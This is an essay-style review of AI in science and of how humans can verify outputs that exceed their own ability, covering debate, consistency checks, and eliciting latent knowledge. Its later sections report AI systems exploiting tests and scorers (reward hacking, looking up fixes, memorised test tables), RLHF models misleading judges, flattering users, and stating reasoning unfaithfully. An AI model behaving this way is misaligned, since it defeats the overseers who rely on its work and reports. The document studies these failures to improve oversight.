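*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) presents three claims that are each plausible but can't all be true:

- AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
- An untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from theories, laws or mechanisms that are themselves scientific knowledge.
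- Scientific knowledge can't be strongly opaque, meaning that no human knows it or has any way of getting at it.

On the second claim, astronomers know that Halley's comet will return in 2061 because they can derive this from a known theory. The claim also explains why a good record may not be enough for knowledge. Someone with one ticket in a million-ticket lottery knows that it will probably lose, but not that it will. The paper also describes a "science guru" who is good at predicting Nobel-worthy discoveries, and argues that the guru's predictions would not be scientific knowledge.

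The paper keeps the first two claims and gives up the third. It assumes that AlphaFold has implicitly learned a principle of protein folding, and argues that this principle is part of scientific knowledge although no human knows it. The argument relies on the philosopher Alexander Bird's view that scientific knowledge belongs to science as a social enterprise and that no individual needs to know it. On his account, something counts as knowledge if people can state it as a proposition, if it has come through procedures that tend to filter out falsehoods, and if it can be used in further research or decisions.

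AlphaFold's predictions meet Bird's conditions fairly well. Anyone can look them up, scientists have tested some of them, and chemists use them to design drugs. The supposed principle does much worse, because nobody can state it. AlphaFold may even have learned shortcuts that don't reflect how proteins fold in nature, a possibility the paper leaves for another investigation.

It seems easier to give up the second claim. The lottery is a poor comparison because the forecast "this ticket will lose" is the same for every ticket, whereas AlphaFold's prediction depends on the particular protein and includes a confidence score for each part of the shape. Alchemists could know from litmus that a liquid was acidic without a theory of acids, although litmus, unlike AlphaFold, touches what it tests. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* considers allowing predictions made from enough data by other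 methods that filter out falsehoods, but replies that this would show only that AlphaFold is reliable, which the paper took as its starting point. But if reliability over similar proteins can justify a belief, a chemist may not need anything more.

People should use the predictions in much the same way whether or not they call them knowledge. A chemist who will test her new drug in the laboratory anyway can treat an untested shape as a hint, as the mathematicians did with the knot network's output. Relying on a shape is riskier when no later step would reveal a mistake in it.

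### Who answers for the result

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, raises a problem that remains even if an AI system is reliable. Scientists depend on work they can't check, so they have to trust their colleagues not to invent data or cut corners. Koskinen argues that this kind of trust makes sense only towards people who can answer for what they do. It extends to instruments because somebody understands them and takes responsibility for them, just as people who cross a bridge trust its engineers. When an AI system is essentially opaque, nobody is in that position, so this trust can't extend to the system.

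Her example of an unexpected failure is a small, brightly coloured patch that Tom Brown and colleagues designed to fool image classifiers. When they photographed a scene containing the patch, the classifiers labelled the photo a toaster, whatever else was in it. A scientist would probably notice if a classifier labelled a seagull a toaster, but might miss an equally serious error that looked more plausible.

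One way to repair the chain is to treat the scientist and the system as a single agent, with the scientist answering for both. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard allow this if the scientist can respond when something goes wrong, but the system's opacity may prevent her from noticing. Andy Clark drops the requirement because people don't monitor their own memories this way. Koskinen replies that historians don't simply accept memories as evidence either. Scientists have to justify their claims publicly, however they arrived at them. For the same reason, she thinks the comparison with opaque human minds fails in science, though Zerilli and colleagues use it for everyday decisions.

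Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, responds that Koskinen sets too strict a standard. If people could take responsibility only for what they fully understood, parents could not be responsible for what their three-year-old does, and scientists could not be responsible for their own conclusions, because they don't fully know how they reach them. Peters thinks it is enough that people can design, monitor and control a system so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. Scientific communities use training, reporting rules and replication to guard against hidden faults in their members' thinking, and developers can use tests and audits similarly. He also worries that Koskinen's view would excuse developers too easily.

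Peters is right about responsibility for harm. A company can answer for a system it doesn't fully understand, just as parents can pay for a window their son has broken. But parents can't vouch for everything their son says, and science needs people who can vouch for results. Tests and audits help, though only with the kinds of error that testers look for or happen to find. Peters's comparison with scientists' minds also works better when a claim comes with public evidence. A referee can examine an argument without knowing how its author thought of it, but she can't do this with a prediction that comes without any argument or evidence.

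### What a record of errors would settle

Hospitals and laboratories could resolve much of this disagreement by recording, for every error by a person or a machine, the kind of case, the harm done and whether anyone noticed in time. With such a record, a hospital could work out when to rely on the system and when its doctors should overrule it. It could also test whether AI systems really make stranger errors than doctors do, and whether the strange errors do more harm. To test the value of explanations, it could give them to some doctors and not to others. If they helped doctors catch more of the machine's errors, that would be a practical reason to require them of AI systems, whether or not we require them of people.

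The record would not show whether a machine has beliefs, or whether AlphaFold's predictions deserve to be called knowledge. Two doctors who agreed about every error and how much harm it did could still disagree on both questions, but they would have no reason to treat the next patient differently from each other.

Measuring harm takes many more cases than measuring accuracy, because a rare error can outweigh all the others. Suppose the AI's ten errors in every 1,000 cases each cause only 1 unit of harm, but it also makes one catastrophic error, causing 1,000 units, in every 10,000 cases. Its errors then cause an average of 110 units of harm per 1,000 cases, more than twice the oncologist's 50. A trial of 1,000 cases would have about a 90 per cent chance of missing the catastrophic error, and the AI would then seem to cause only about 10 units.

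## Can people judge outputs that exceed their own ability?

A hospital can record an error only if somebody recognises it. If an AI system knows more than the doctors, they may record some of its correct answers as errors and miss some of its actual errors. The record would then mainly show how often the system agrees with the doctors.

People usually ask an expert to judge whether an output is accurate. If expert approval is the standard, an output is acceptable when a competent person has examined it carefully and approved it.

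### The case for asking an expert

Every other standard depends on experts somewhere, because someone has to write the reference answers, decide what a program must do and judge whether a plan's side effects are tolerable. Experts also notice faults that nobody thought to test for, as METR's maintainers did when they rejected working but badly written code. They don't have to be as good as the person they are judging, just as a conductor who can't play the oboe can still hear that the oboist is flat.

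The conductor can do this because she can hear when a note is flat. A judge who can't detect mistakes directly has to rely on signs such as clear writing, a confident tone and resemblance to earlier correct work. These signs are useful when a person did the writing, because someone who explains a subject clearly usually knows it. They are less useful when developers have trained a system to win approval, since the system may learn to produce the signs without the knowledge.

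Experts can also reject good work. One commentator thought AlphaGo's move 37 was a mistake. If a judge approves only answers that match her own, her mistakes have the same effect as wrong reference answers in a test, and a system that copies her mistakes will score higher than one that is always right.

### Training a system to win approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the second rates highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes a model more accurate or only more convincing.

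In one task, the model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (nearly 4,000 words). It chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote programs. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests on it. Wen and colleagues knew the right answers because other people had worked them out without a time limit.

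They trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with a scoring model based on people's general preferences between chatbots and once with one based on people's verdicts on this kind of question. For programs they used the two easiest tests as a stand-in for human judges, who had mostly written a few simple tests. This is how the judges' verdicts changed after training:

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
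|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, verdicts on answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved, and *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points in the set-up where approval rose by 9.4. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers used more convincing made-up evidence and no longer contradicted themselves. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the judges wrote.

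In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later tried to reproduce part of this work. They found that the training software had cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases. The scoring model never saw the passage at all, so about the best the system could learn was to guess and then argue well.

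When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the part with human judges. Wen's team replied that the limits in their original study were deliberate, because real judges also work with limited information.

That reply is fair about the judges but not about the system. The worrying case is a system that can find the truth when its judges can't, but here the system usually couldn't find it either. The original figures are therefore weak evidence of how much ordinary training misleads people.

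Better evidence comes from a Google DeepMind study, though its judge was an AI model rather than a person. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems that it could learn to solve, and rewarded it whenever a weaker model accepted its solution. They used the true answers only to measure how often the solutions were correct. The weaker model's approval kept rising, but after a while the share of correct solutions fell.

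*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a similar case with real users, in which an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely flattering. When one user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, the model called this "incredibly powerful".

### What agreement between judges reveals

Without trusted answers, people can still learn something about the judges from how often they disagree. Suppose two annotators label the same pictures, each is right with probability a, and their errors are independent. Both are right with probability a × a, or a². Whenever both are right they agree, because there is only one right answer. They may sometimes agree on a wrong answer too, which can only raise the total. So

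P(agree) ≥ a², and therefore a ≤ √P(agree).

If they agree on 81 per cent of the pictures, neither can be right more than 90 per cent of the time.

The bound works in only one direction. With two possible labels, independent annotators who are each right with probability a agree when both are right or both are wrong. If they agree 81% of the time, then a² + (1 − a)² = 0.81, so a is about 0.89 or 0.11. The same rate of agreement could come from two annotators who are usually right or two who are usually wrong.

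The cap still holds if the annotators tend to be right about the same pictures, because the share they both get right is then more than a². It can fail if they are good at different things. Two annotators who each label half the pictures correctly, but never the same half, could disagree on every picture. The formula would then put their accuracy at zero when it is really 50 per cent.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) combines this upper bound on annotators' average accuracy with a lower bound on a model's accuracy. For more than two annotators, the upper bound is the square root of the average agreement over all pairs. The lower bound is the rate at which the model agrees with the annotators' combined label, such as a majority vote. The paper shows that the lower bound holds if, whenever the combined label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the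 right answer than any particular wrong one.

Suppose the combined label is right for 900 of 1,000 pictures, and the model matches it on 880 of those. On the other 100, the model gives the right answer 60 times, the annotators' wrong answer 30 times and a different wrong answer 10 times. It agrees with the annotators on 910 pictures but is right about 940. Agreement understates the model's accuracy here because the model avoids 60 of the annotators' mistakes and shares only 30.

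If a model's lower bound is above the annotators' cap, it must be more accurate than the average annotator. Xu and colleagues applied this to published results on two language tasks:

| Task | Cap on average annotator | Best model's lower bound | Confidence that the model is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive or negative? | 93.9% | 97.1% | 62% |
| Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it or neither? | 87.9% | 91.9% | over 99.9% |

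Confidence is higher for the second task mainly because it has 10,000 test items instead of 1,821. The confidence figures account for random variation in the sample but not for the chance that the assumptions are wrong.

The assumption about the model is the doubtful one, because developers train models on people's labels and a model may learn people's mistakes too. If the model in the example had repeated 80 of the annotators' 100 errors and corrected only 15, it would have agreed with them on 960 pictures and labelled 895 correctly. Xu and colleagues checked their assumptions on pictures of coloured shapes, where a computer could find the right answer by counting, and the assumptions held. They advise other researchers to collect a few true labels to check theirs, but in the hardest cases nobody can supply any.

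Agreement bounds can therefore refute a claim that a group of judges is 95 per cent accurate. If the assumptions hold, they can also confirm that a model beats the average annotator, who in these tasks was not necessarily an expert. They can't show whether any single output is right.

### Catching contradictions

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) test AI systems on questions whose true answers must be related in a known way. If a system's answers aren't related in that way, at least one of them is wrong. People can tell this without knowing the correct answers, just as a court can tell that a witness has said something false if he claims he was in Leeds all day and also had lunch in Paris, even if it doesn't know where he was.

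In chess, turning the board round makes no difference when there are no pawns and nobody can castle, so a program should give both versions the same evaluation. Its evaluation also should not change after a player makes the only legal move. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, which plays far better than any person and rates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Turning or reflecting the board changed the rating by more than 0.5 in about 180 of 200,000 positions. In another position, from a master-level game, Leela recommended a move that let its opponent force checkmate. It put its chance of winning at 68 per cent before the move and at zero afterwards.

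Such failures are rare, and people who search at random will miss most of them. A search that kept modifying positions to make Leela's ratings differ more found up to nine times as many serious failures as random search did. Giving Leela eight times as much calculation reduced the failures by a factor of three to seven.

For forecasts, Fluri and colleagues used four rules:

- The chances that an event will and won't happen must add up to 1.
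- Rewording a question must not change the forecast.
- Some quantities can move in only one direction, such as the number of people who have ever climbed Everest.
- The chance of A times the chance of B given A must equal the chance of B times the chance of A given B, since both are the chance that A and B happen together.

GPT-4 broke these rules by a wide margin in 11, 12.5, 16 and 59 per cent of cases, respectively. GPT-3.5 did worse on all four. Both models are long out of date, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems, but anyone could run the same tests today without waiting for the events to happen.

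The legal tests used judgements on which people disagree. GPT-3.5 decided whether 1,560 suspects should get bail, then decided again after the researchers had made their criminal records better or worse. In 78 cases it refused bail to the original suspect but granted it to the same suspect with a worse record, which people can recognise as a mistake without knowing who deserves bail.

Passing such tests doesn't show that a system's answers are true. A chess program that rated every position as a draw would pass all the chess tests. A forecaster who gave every event a 50 per cent chance would satisfy the first, second and fourth forecasting rules. A system might also learn to satisfy the rules that people test and no others. When the researchers told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, its rate of serious failures fell from 11 to 3 per cent on the first rule but rose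 from 12.5 to 17 per cent on rewording.

Fluri and colleagues conclude that forecasts from such inconsistent models are inherently untrustworthy. That seems too strong in general, since Leela also contradicts itself and still beats everyone. A contradiction means one of the outputs is wrong, usually without showing which, and the rate of contradictions shows how careful people should be with the rest. This assumes that the consistency rule holds, which is certain for a rotated chessboard but less so for a reworded question, because the new wording may mean something slightly different.

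### Help from a second system

A judge who can't find a mistake alone may recognise it when someone points it out. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. They hoped that defending a lie would be harder than exposing one. Researchers usually compare such debates with consultancy, in which the judge hears a single AI adviser that has to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

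Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested AI debate and a single AI adviser with 68 people, half of whom were sceptical of mainstream views about Covid-19. These judges decided whether claims about the disease were true, and the AI systems could cite scientific sources. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, whereas with a single adviser it fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. When judges started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, only 49 per cent still had it at the end.

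*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study, with 507 people, on ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic airliners. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate, while a single adviser again brought no improvement (51.3 per cent before and 48.8 after). Part of the gain from debate may be less impressive than it looks, because there were only two answers to choose from and people who started at 41 per cent would have reached about 50 by guessing at random. When Carro and colleagues combined several judges' verdicts and gave more weight to the confident ones, the groups were right 65.3 per cent of the time.

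AI judges benefited less consistently. When given no instructions about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent after reading the debates, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79, a drop that could be due to chance.

The comparison with a single adviser is also a little unfair, because a real adviser would not argue for the wrong answer half the time. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had the adviser defend its own solution to a programming or logic problem, then added a critic that could agree or disagree. The critic made a weaker AI judge better at telling right solutions from wrong ones in three of five combinations of models and made no difference in the other two. It helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising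 them. Further rounds of argument after the first critique brought no measurable improvement.

Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible. If a critic tells the engineer that her new code fails when a customer has two payments on the same day, she can enter two such payments and see whether it fails. She doesn't have to understand the code or trust the critic. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends this idea by having AI systems work together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can check.

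A critic can also make it harder for a system to learn to fool its judge. When Kenton and colleagues added one to their training, the weaker model stayed a good judge for much longer. The trained model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and did not decline afterwards. The peak was 72.6 per cent without the critic and 77.3 per cent when they trained on the true answers. But they had to limit the length of the critiques, because in early trials without a limit, the critic learned to write very long ones and won nearly every time. The judge favoured long answers.

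Debate can show that an output is wrong when the critic finds a flaw that the judge can check. If a capable critic finds nothing, that is some evidence that the output is correct, but only if the critic would have noticed a mistake and had a reason to report it. In most of these experiments, the critic or opposing debater was a copy of the model it was criticising, so the two probably tended to miss many of the same mistakes.

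### Teaching the method to experts

Another approach, unlike those so far, is to teach the judges what the system knows so that its outputs no longer exceed their ability.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. They searched the numbers inside its neural network for patterns that corresponded to ideas about how to play. They kept those that seemed to be missing from human games and that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples. Then they picked chess positions in which each idea mattered.

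Four of the best chess players in the world studied moves chosen by AlphaZero. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first chose moves in a set of positions, then saw AlphaZero's choices, and finally chose moves in new positions that involved the same ideas. All four did better in the last round than in the first.

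So experts can learn at least some of what a stronger system has discovered by itself. Four players are too few to show how much of their improvement came from AlphaZero's ideas and how much from practice with this kind of puzzle. The researchers also counted a move as right if AlphaZero chose it, so the players had become better at matching AlphaZero's moves. In chess that is nearly the same as playing better, because AlphaZero's results had already shown its strength. In medicine or economics, experts might learn a mistake from a system with no such record, and their scores on its puzzles would still rise.

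A fairer test would be whether the experts do better at something the system doesn't grade, such as winning games against opponents who haven't had the lessons. If they do, the method probably works. Experts who understand a method can also try to refute it by looking for cases where it should fail. But teaching only works if the method is simple enough for people to learn, and Schut and colleagues deliberately chose ideas that were. Teaching is also slow, so it wouldn't suit the engineer who has to decide this week.

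### Answers that are revealed later

To find out how well these methods work, researchers need tasks with answers that the judges can't find but someone will later reveal. The experiments on debate and approval already do this to a limited extent, because the researchers knew the answers and the judges didn't. But people could have answered most of those questions with more time or a good library, so the judges lacked time or knowledge rather than ability.

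CASP, a regular biology contest, has provided better material since 1994. Its organisers collect predictions of the shapes of proteins that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The contest tests the systems that make the predictions, but it could also test how well people judge them. Before the shapes are published, the organisers could show biologists a mixture of good and bad predictions and ask which they would accept. Some biologists would judge alone, and the others would each get one form of help: a debate, the results of consistency checks, or lessons in the system's method. Forecasts of elections or clinical trials could serve the same purpose.

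Researchers should report both how often each group accepts right outputs and how often it accepts wrong ones, because a judge who approves everything would score perfectly on the first measure. They would need about 356 independent verdicts in each group to tell 70 per cent accuracy from 60 per cent at the usual significance level and power.

A second round should use outputs from a system trained to win these judges' approval. Judges who are good at catching ordinary mistakes may be much worse at catching mistakes that survived training because similar judges missed them.

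The engineer can run a small version of this test. She asks a colleague to hide one fault in each of 10 programs, then gives them to her company's code reviewers along with 10 programs he hasn't changed. If the reviewers find only 4 of the faults, their approval of the new program is weak evidence that it is correct. If they find all 10, she learns less, because her colleague could hide only the kinds of fault he could think of.

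## Can correctness be verified without looking at the system's reasoning?

The engineer's reviewers look for faults in the program and ignore whatever produced it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think this kind of inspection may be enough for a power plant's software, but will not be enough for a general AI system, which will work in situations its makers never pictured. People would have to verify "what the system is trying to do" instead.

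A system can "try" to do something without having a mind. Deep Blue tried to win in the sense that its search picked moves that scored well on an estimate of winning, and its programmers knew this because they had written the search. Nobody writes down the goal of a trained neural network, so people have to find it some other way.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky's question about safety also applies to correctness. Training might select a system for writing programs that work on every input, or only for writing programs that pass tests. The more wrong programs the engineer's tests let through, the more she needs to know which kind of system wrote her code.

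### What a passed check is worth after a search

Suppose an AI system generates 10,000 candidate programs for a task. Of these, 1,000 are correct, and all of them pass a check. Another 100 are wrong but pass anyway, so about 91 per cent of the programs that pass are correct. On a harder task, only 10 of the 10,000 might be correct, while 100 wrong ones still pass. Then only about 9 per cent of the programs that pass are correct.

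| Task and check | Correct | Wrong but pass | Share of passes that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier task | 1,000 | 100 | 91% |
| Harder task, same check | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| Harder task, stricter check | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| Harder task, check that admits no wrong outputs | 10 | 0 | 100% |

If c is the share of candidate programs that are correct and w is the share that are wrong but pass, a program that passes is correct with probability c / (c + w). The check stops about 99 per cent of wrong programs on both tasks, but a program that passes is less likely to be correct on the harder task because correct programs are rarer there. The person who ordered the search may never notice this, since she sees only the program that passed and none of the thousands that failed.

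Ranking the candidates can make a wrong result more likely. Suppose the search keeps the fastest program that passes, and the correct programs run twice as fast as the original. A wrong program that passes but skips most of the work might run 50 times as fast. The search would then return a wrong program even on the easier task, where 91 per cent of passing programs are correct.

The argument fails when w is zero, because a check that admits no wrong outputs passes only correct ones, however rare those are and however long the search went on. Multiplying two factors is such a check, and so is a proof checker if it has no bugs and the statement is the right one. Other checks have to be very strict to come close. To be 95 per cent sure of a passing program on the harder task, the engineer would need a check that lets through no more than about one wrong program for every 19,000 candidates.

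At the other extreme, c can be zero. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made "impossible" versions of common tests, which no legitimate solution could pass, so every pass came from an exploit. According to NIST, some leading models exploited the tests in most cases, and more capable models generally did so more often.

### Systems that exploited the check

AI researchers usually call this behaviour reward hacking, because systems often learn it from training that rewards them for passing checks. The evaluator METR reported a case in OpenAI's o3 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). When asked to speed up a program that trains a language model, o3 exploited the scoring in every run. Exploits were 43 times more common on a set of tasks where the model could see how the scoring worked than on another set where it usually couldn't.

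Telling a model not to cheat does not reliably help. MIRI's overview *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) lists a test in which the rate of reward hacking was 80 per cent with the original instructions and 95 per cent when the instructions asked for only the methods that the task's designer probably intended. In *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a student on a safety course repeated the speed-up task and found exploits in all ten runs. Clearer instructions made no difference, but an instruction that described the situation more fully reduced the exploits to three runs in ten. These are small samples, and wording that works for one model may not work for another.

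Other systems have looked up the answer. Many programming tests use real bugs that somebody has already fixed, so the fix may be on the web or in the project's stored history. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes how the coding company Cursor had an AI auditor read 731 complete records of Claude Opus 4.8 working on SWE-bench Pro. In 63 per cent of its successful runs, the model had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. When Cursor removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent, and the score of Cursor's own model fell from 74.7 to 54.0 per cent.

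These figures also suggest that Opus could have solved most of the problems it looked up. If Opus retrieved 63 per cent of its successes, it looked up answers to about 55 per cent of all the tasks, but its score fell by only 14 points without access to the fixes. So a retrieved answer is weak evidence that the model couldn't solve the problem itself, and no evidence that it could, which is what the test was supposed to measure.

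A sudden rise in a score can reveal an exploit. At the AI company Poolside, a model in training gained 20 per cent on SWE-bench Pro over one weekend, which would have put it at the top of the leaderboard. Adams, Patankar and Martin report in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that staff became suspicious because the model had not improved on other tests. The project histories in the test still contained the fixes the model was supposed to produce.

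In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) removed the fixes before testing models on 20 hard tasks. Nearly every model still searched for the answer in at least one run, mostly on the hardest tasks. That fits the calculation above, since a harder task makes correct programs rarer without reducing the incentive to take shortcuts. Gui thinks the models learned to do this in training environments that leaked answers. However, the experiment counted only attempts to find the answer, none of which could succeed.

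AI systems differ in how often they take shortcuts. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on multi-step tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. At least one model never took them. In one comparison, reinforcement learning was associated with a rise in the shortcut rate from 0.6 to 13.9 per cent.

Exploits are more common on longer tasks. *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), which covers METR's work with several AI companies, reports them in at least 16 per cent of successful runs on tasks that would take a person eight hours or more. Exploits can even prevent a reliable estimate of a model's ability. METR estimates a "time horizon" for each model, which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6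 Sol cheats on software tests*, the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the runs with exploits. METR did not consider any of these figures reliable.

### Programs that pass tests of their parts

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave AI systems 30 longer programming tasks, ranging from building a small file reader to building the core of an operating system. The systems could see tests of each feature separately, but hidden tests combined the features as ordinary users would. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test would do both in a single query.

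The systems passed nearly all the visible tests but fewer of the hidden ones, and the gap grew by about 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. One "compiler", which should have translated any valid program into a form the computer could run, was a 2,900-line table that matched the visible tests.

Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad, because a program with features that work separately but not together may just be badly designed. The table of memorised tests is a clear exploit, but many of the other failures may not be. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation between runs. The cause makes little difference to someone relying on the visible tests, though. Letting the systems search for longer did not remove the gap, and in several set-ups the worst cases got worse.

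The engineer's own task, making an existing program faster, has the same problem. Shetty and Jain (2025) run GSO, a set of such tasks, and found that some models had removed features or tuned the code to the test inputs. They now give each passing change to another AI model, along with the tests and a human expert's version, and take a majority vote on whether the improvement is real.

### Searches that exploited mathematical scorers

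Even in mathematics, where people can define exactly what they want, a computer often has to approximate the definition, and a search can exploit the approximation. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, call this a "cheating phenomenon" and describe how it arose in their work with AlphaEvolve on 67 problems.

In one of the problems, Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a polygon in which every vertex has four others equally far away. The team's first scorer counted distances as equal if they differed by only a tiny amount. AlphaEvolve put many of the vertices in almost the same place, so that their distances from any other vertex were almost equal. The team then changed the score to penalise very short sides, and AlphaEvolve found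 polygons in which every vertex had three others at the same distance, but none in which every vertex had four.

Another problem is to find the largest sofa that can get round a corner in a corridor. If the scorer checks the sofa's position only at certain moments, it can miss times when the sofa passes through the wall. So the team counted only the parts of the sofa that they could prove stayed inside the corridor the whole time. With this stricter scorer, AlphaEvolve found a sofa within 0.02 per cent of the largest possible size. For a three-dimensional version, it found a shape with a volume of at least 1.81, while the team estimated the best earlier candidate at 1.77.

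In a third case, the task was to tile an n-by-n grid with as few rectangles as possible, leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. The team scored programs only on grids where n was a perfect square. AlphaEvolve found a program that used no apparent trick and was optimal for all of those grids, using the minimum 2,112 tiles when n is 2,025, but it was unreliable for other sizes. A user who saw only the scores would have had no reason to expect that unreliability.

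To be certain of a result about sets of points in three dimensions, Georgiev and colleagues had another AI system write a proof for Lean. They could do this only where the proof was simple enough, and in four dimensions they had to check the proof by hand. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve's customers, lists exploits of the scoring function among the risks to plan for.

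### The diamond and the camera

Better tests help with these cases because people can see the programs and polygons. A plan for acting in the world is harder to check, since people learn about its effects only through what they can observe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate this difficulty in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with the example of a building that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the building because it has too many sensors and moving parts for any person to operate.

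Part of this system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out a sequence whose video they like. A video may appear to show the diamond on its pedestal because the system has stopped a thief, or because the thief has swapped the diamond for a fake or interfered with the camera. A person watching can't tell which happened, so a plan can make every observation look right and still lose the diamond.

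Christiano and colleagues favour adding more cameras but don't want to depend on them, because a system that can search through more complicated plans may find a wrong one that looks right on every camera. In terms of the earlier calculation, each camera reduces the number of wrong plans that pass, but nobody can show that the number is zero.

The predictor may contain the missing information. To predict correctly that the camera will still show a diamond after the thief tampers with it, the predictor has to account for the tampering somewhere in its calculations. If people could extract that fact, they could reject the plan without understanding how the trick worked. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of extracting such information "eliciting latent knowledge."

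An obvious approach is to train another part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would supply the answers for easy cases, where they can tell what happened, and hope that the reporter also answers correctly in hard ones. But there are two rules it might learn:

- The direct translator finds what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into words.
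- The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

In easy cases the translator and the simulator give the same answers, so training can't distinguish them. If the diamond is stolen using a trick that would fool a person, the translator reports that it is gone, but the simulator reports that it is safe. Mistakes by the people labelling the cases make training more likely to produce the wrong rule, the simulator. Suppose they label 1,000 cases and get 10 wrong because the video misled them. The simulator can match all 1,000 labels, but the translator matches only 990.

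### Proposals, and a proof of what training can't guarantee

Christiano and colleagues tested each proposal by looking for a case in which it would fail. Some proposals improve the training answers, for example by giving people AI assistants that help them understand more complicated plans. This makes more cases easy to judge, but even the best-informed person has limits, and a reporter that simulated her would still match the training answers.

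Another group of proposals penalises reporters that are complicated or slow, in the hope that translating is simpler than simulating a person. That may be true when the predictor represents the world much as people do, but if it uses quite different concepts, simulating a person could be easier.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which had published the report, offered prizes for new ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, but nobody found a method that worked in every case the judges could think of.

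*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that training a system only on judgments of its behavior can't guarantee that it will report what it believes. Even when the judges make no mistakes during training, the system may learn to simulate them instead if they would make mistakes in other situations. If they make mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every system that does as well as possible by their standard simulates them.

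Suppose an AI system learns to predict whether programs are correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if all her labels are right, they fit both the rule "the program is correct" and the rule "the engineer would call it correct". The rules differ only for programs with faults too subtle for her to find, which are the ones she needs help with.

The theorem proves less than the paper's title suggests. Training that can't distinguish the two rules might still produce the honest one, and the theorem doesn't show how often. It also applies only to methods that treat systems the same when they perform equally well. A method that looked inside the systems could select one over the other, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally, to provide feedback during training. However, they simplify the problem by assuming that people and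 the system describe the world with the same variables.

### Does the stated reasoning match what happened?

The simplest way to examine a system's reasoning would be to read the reasons it writes out before it answers. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether these reasons include what changed the answer. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had very probably caused the switch. The hint appeared in the written reasons in only 25 per cent of such cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1.

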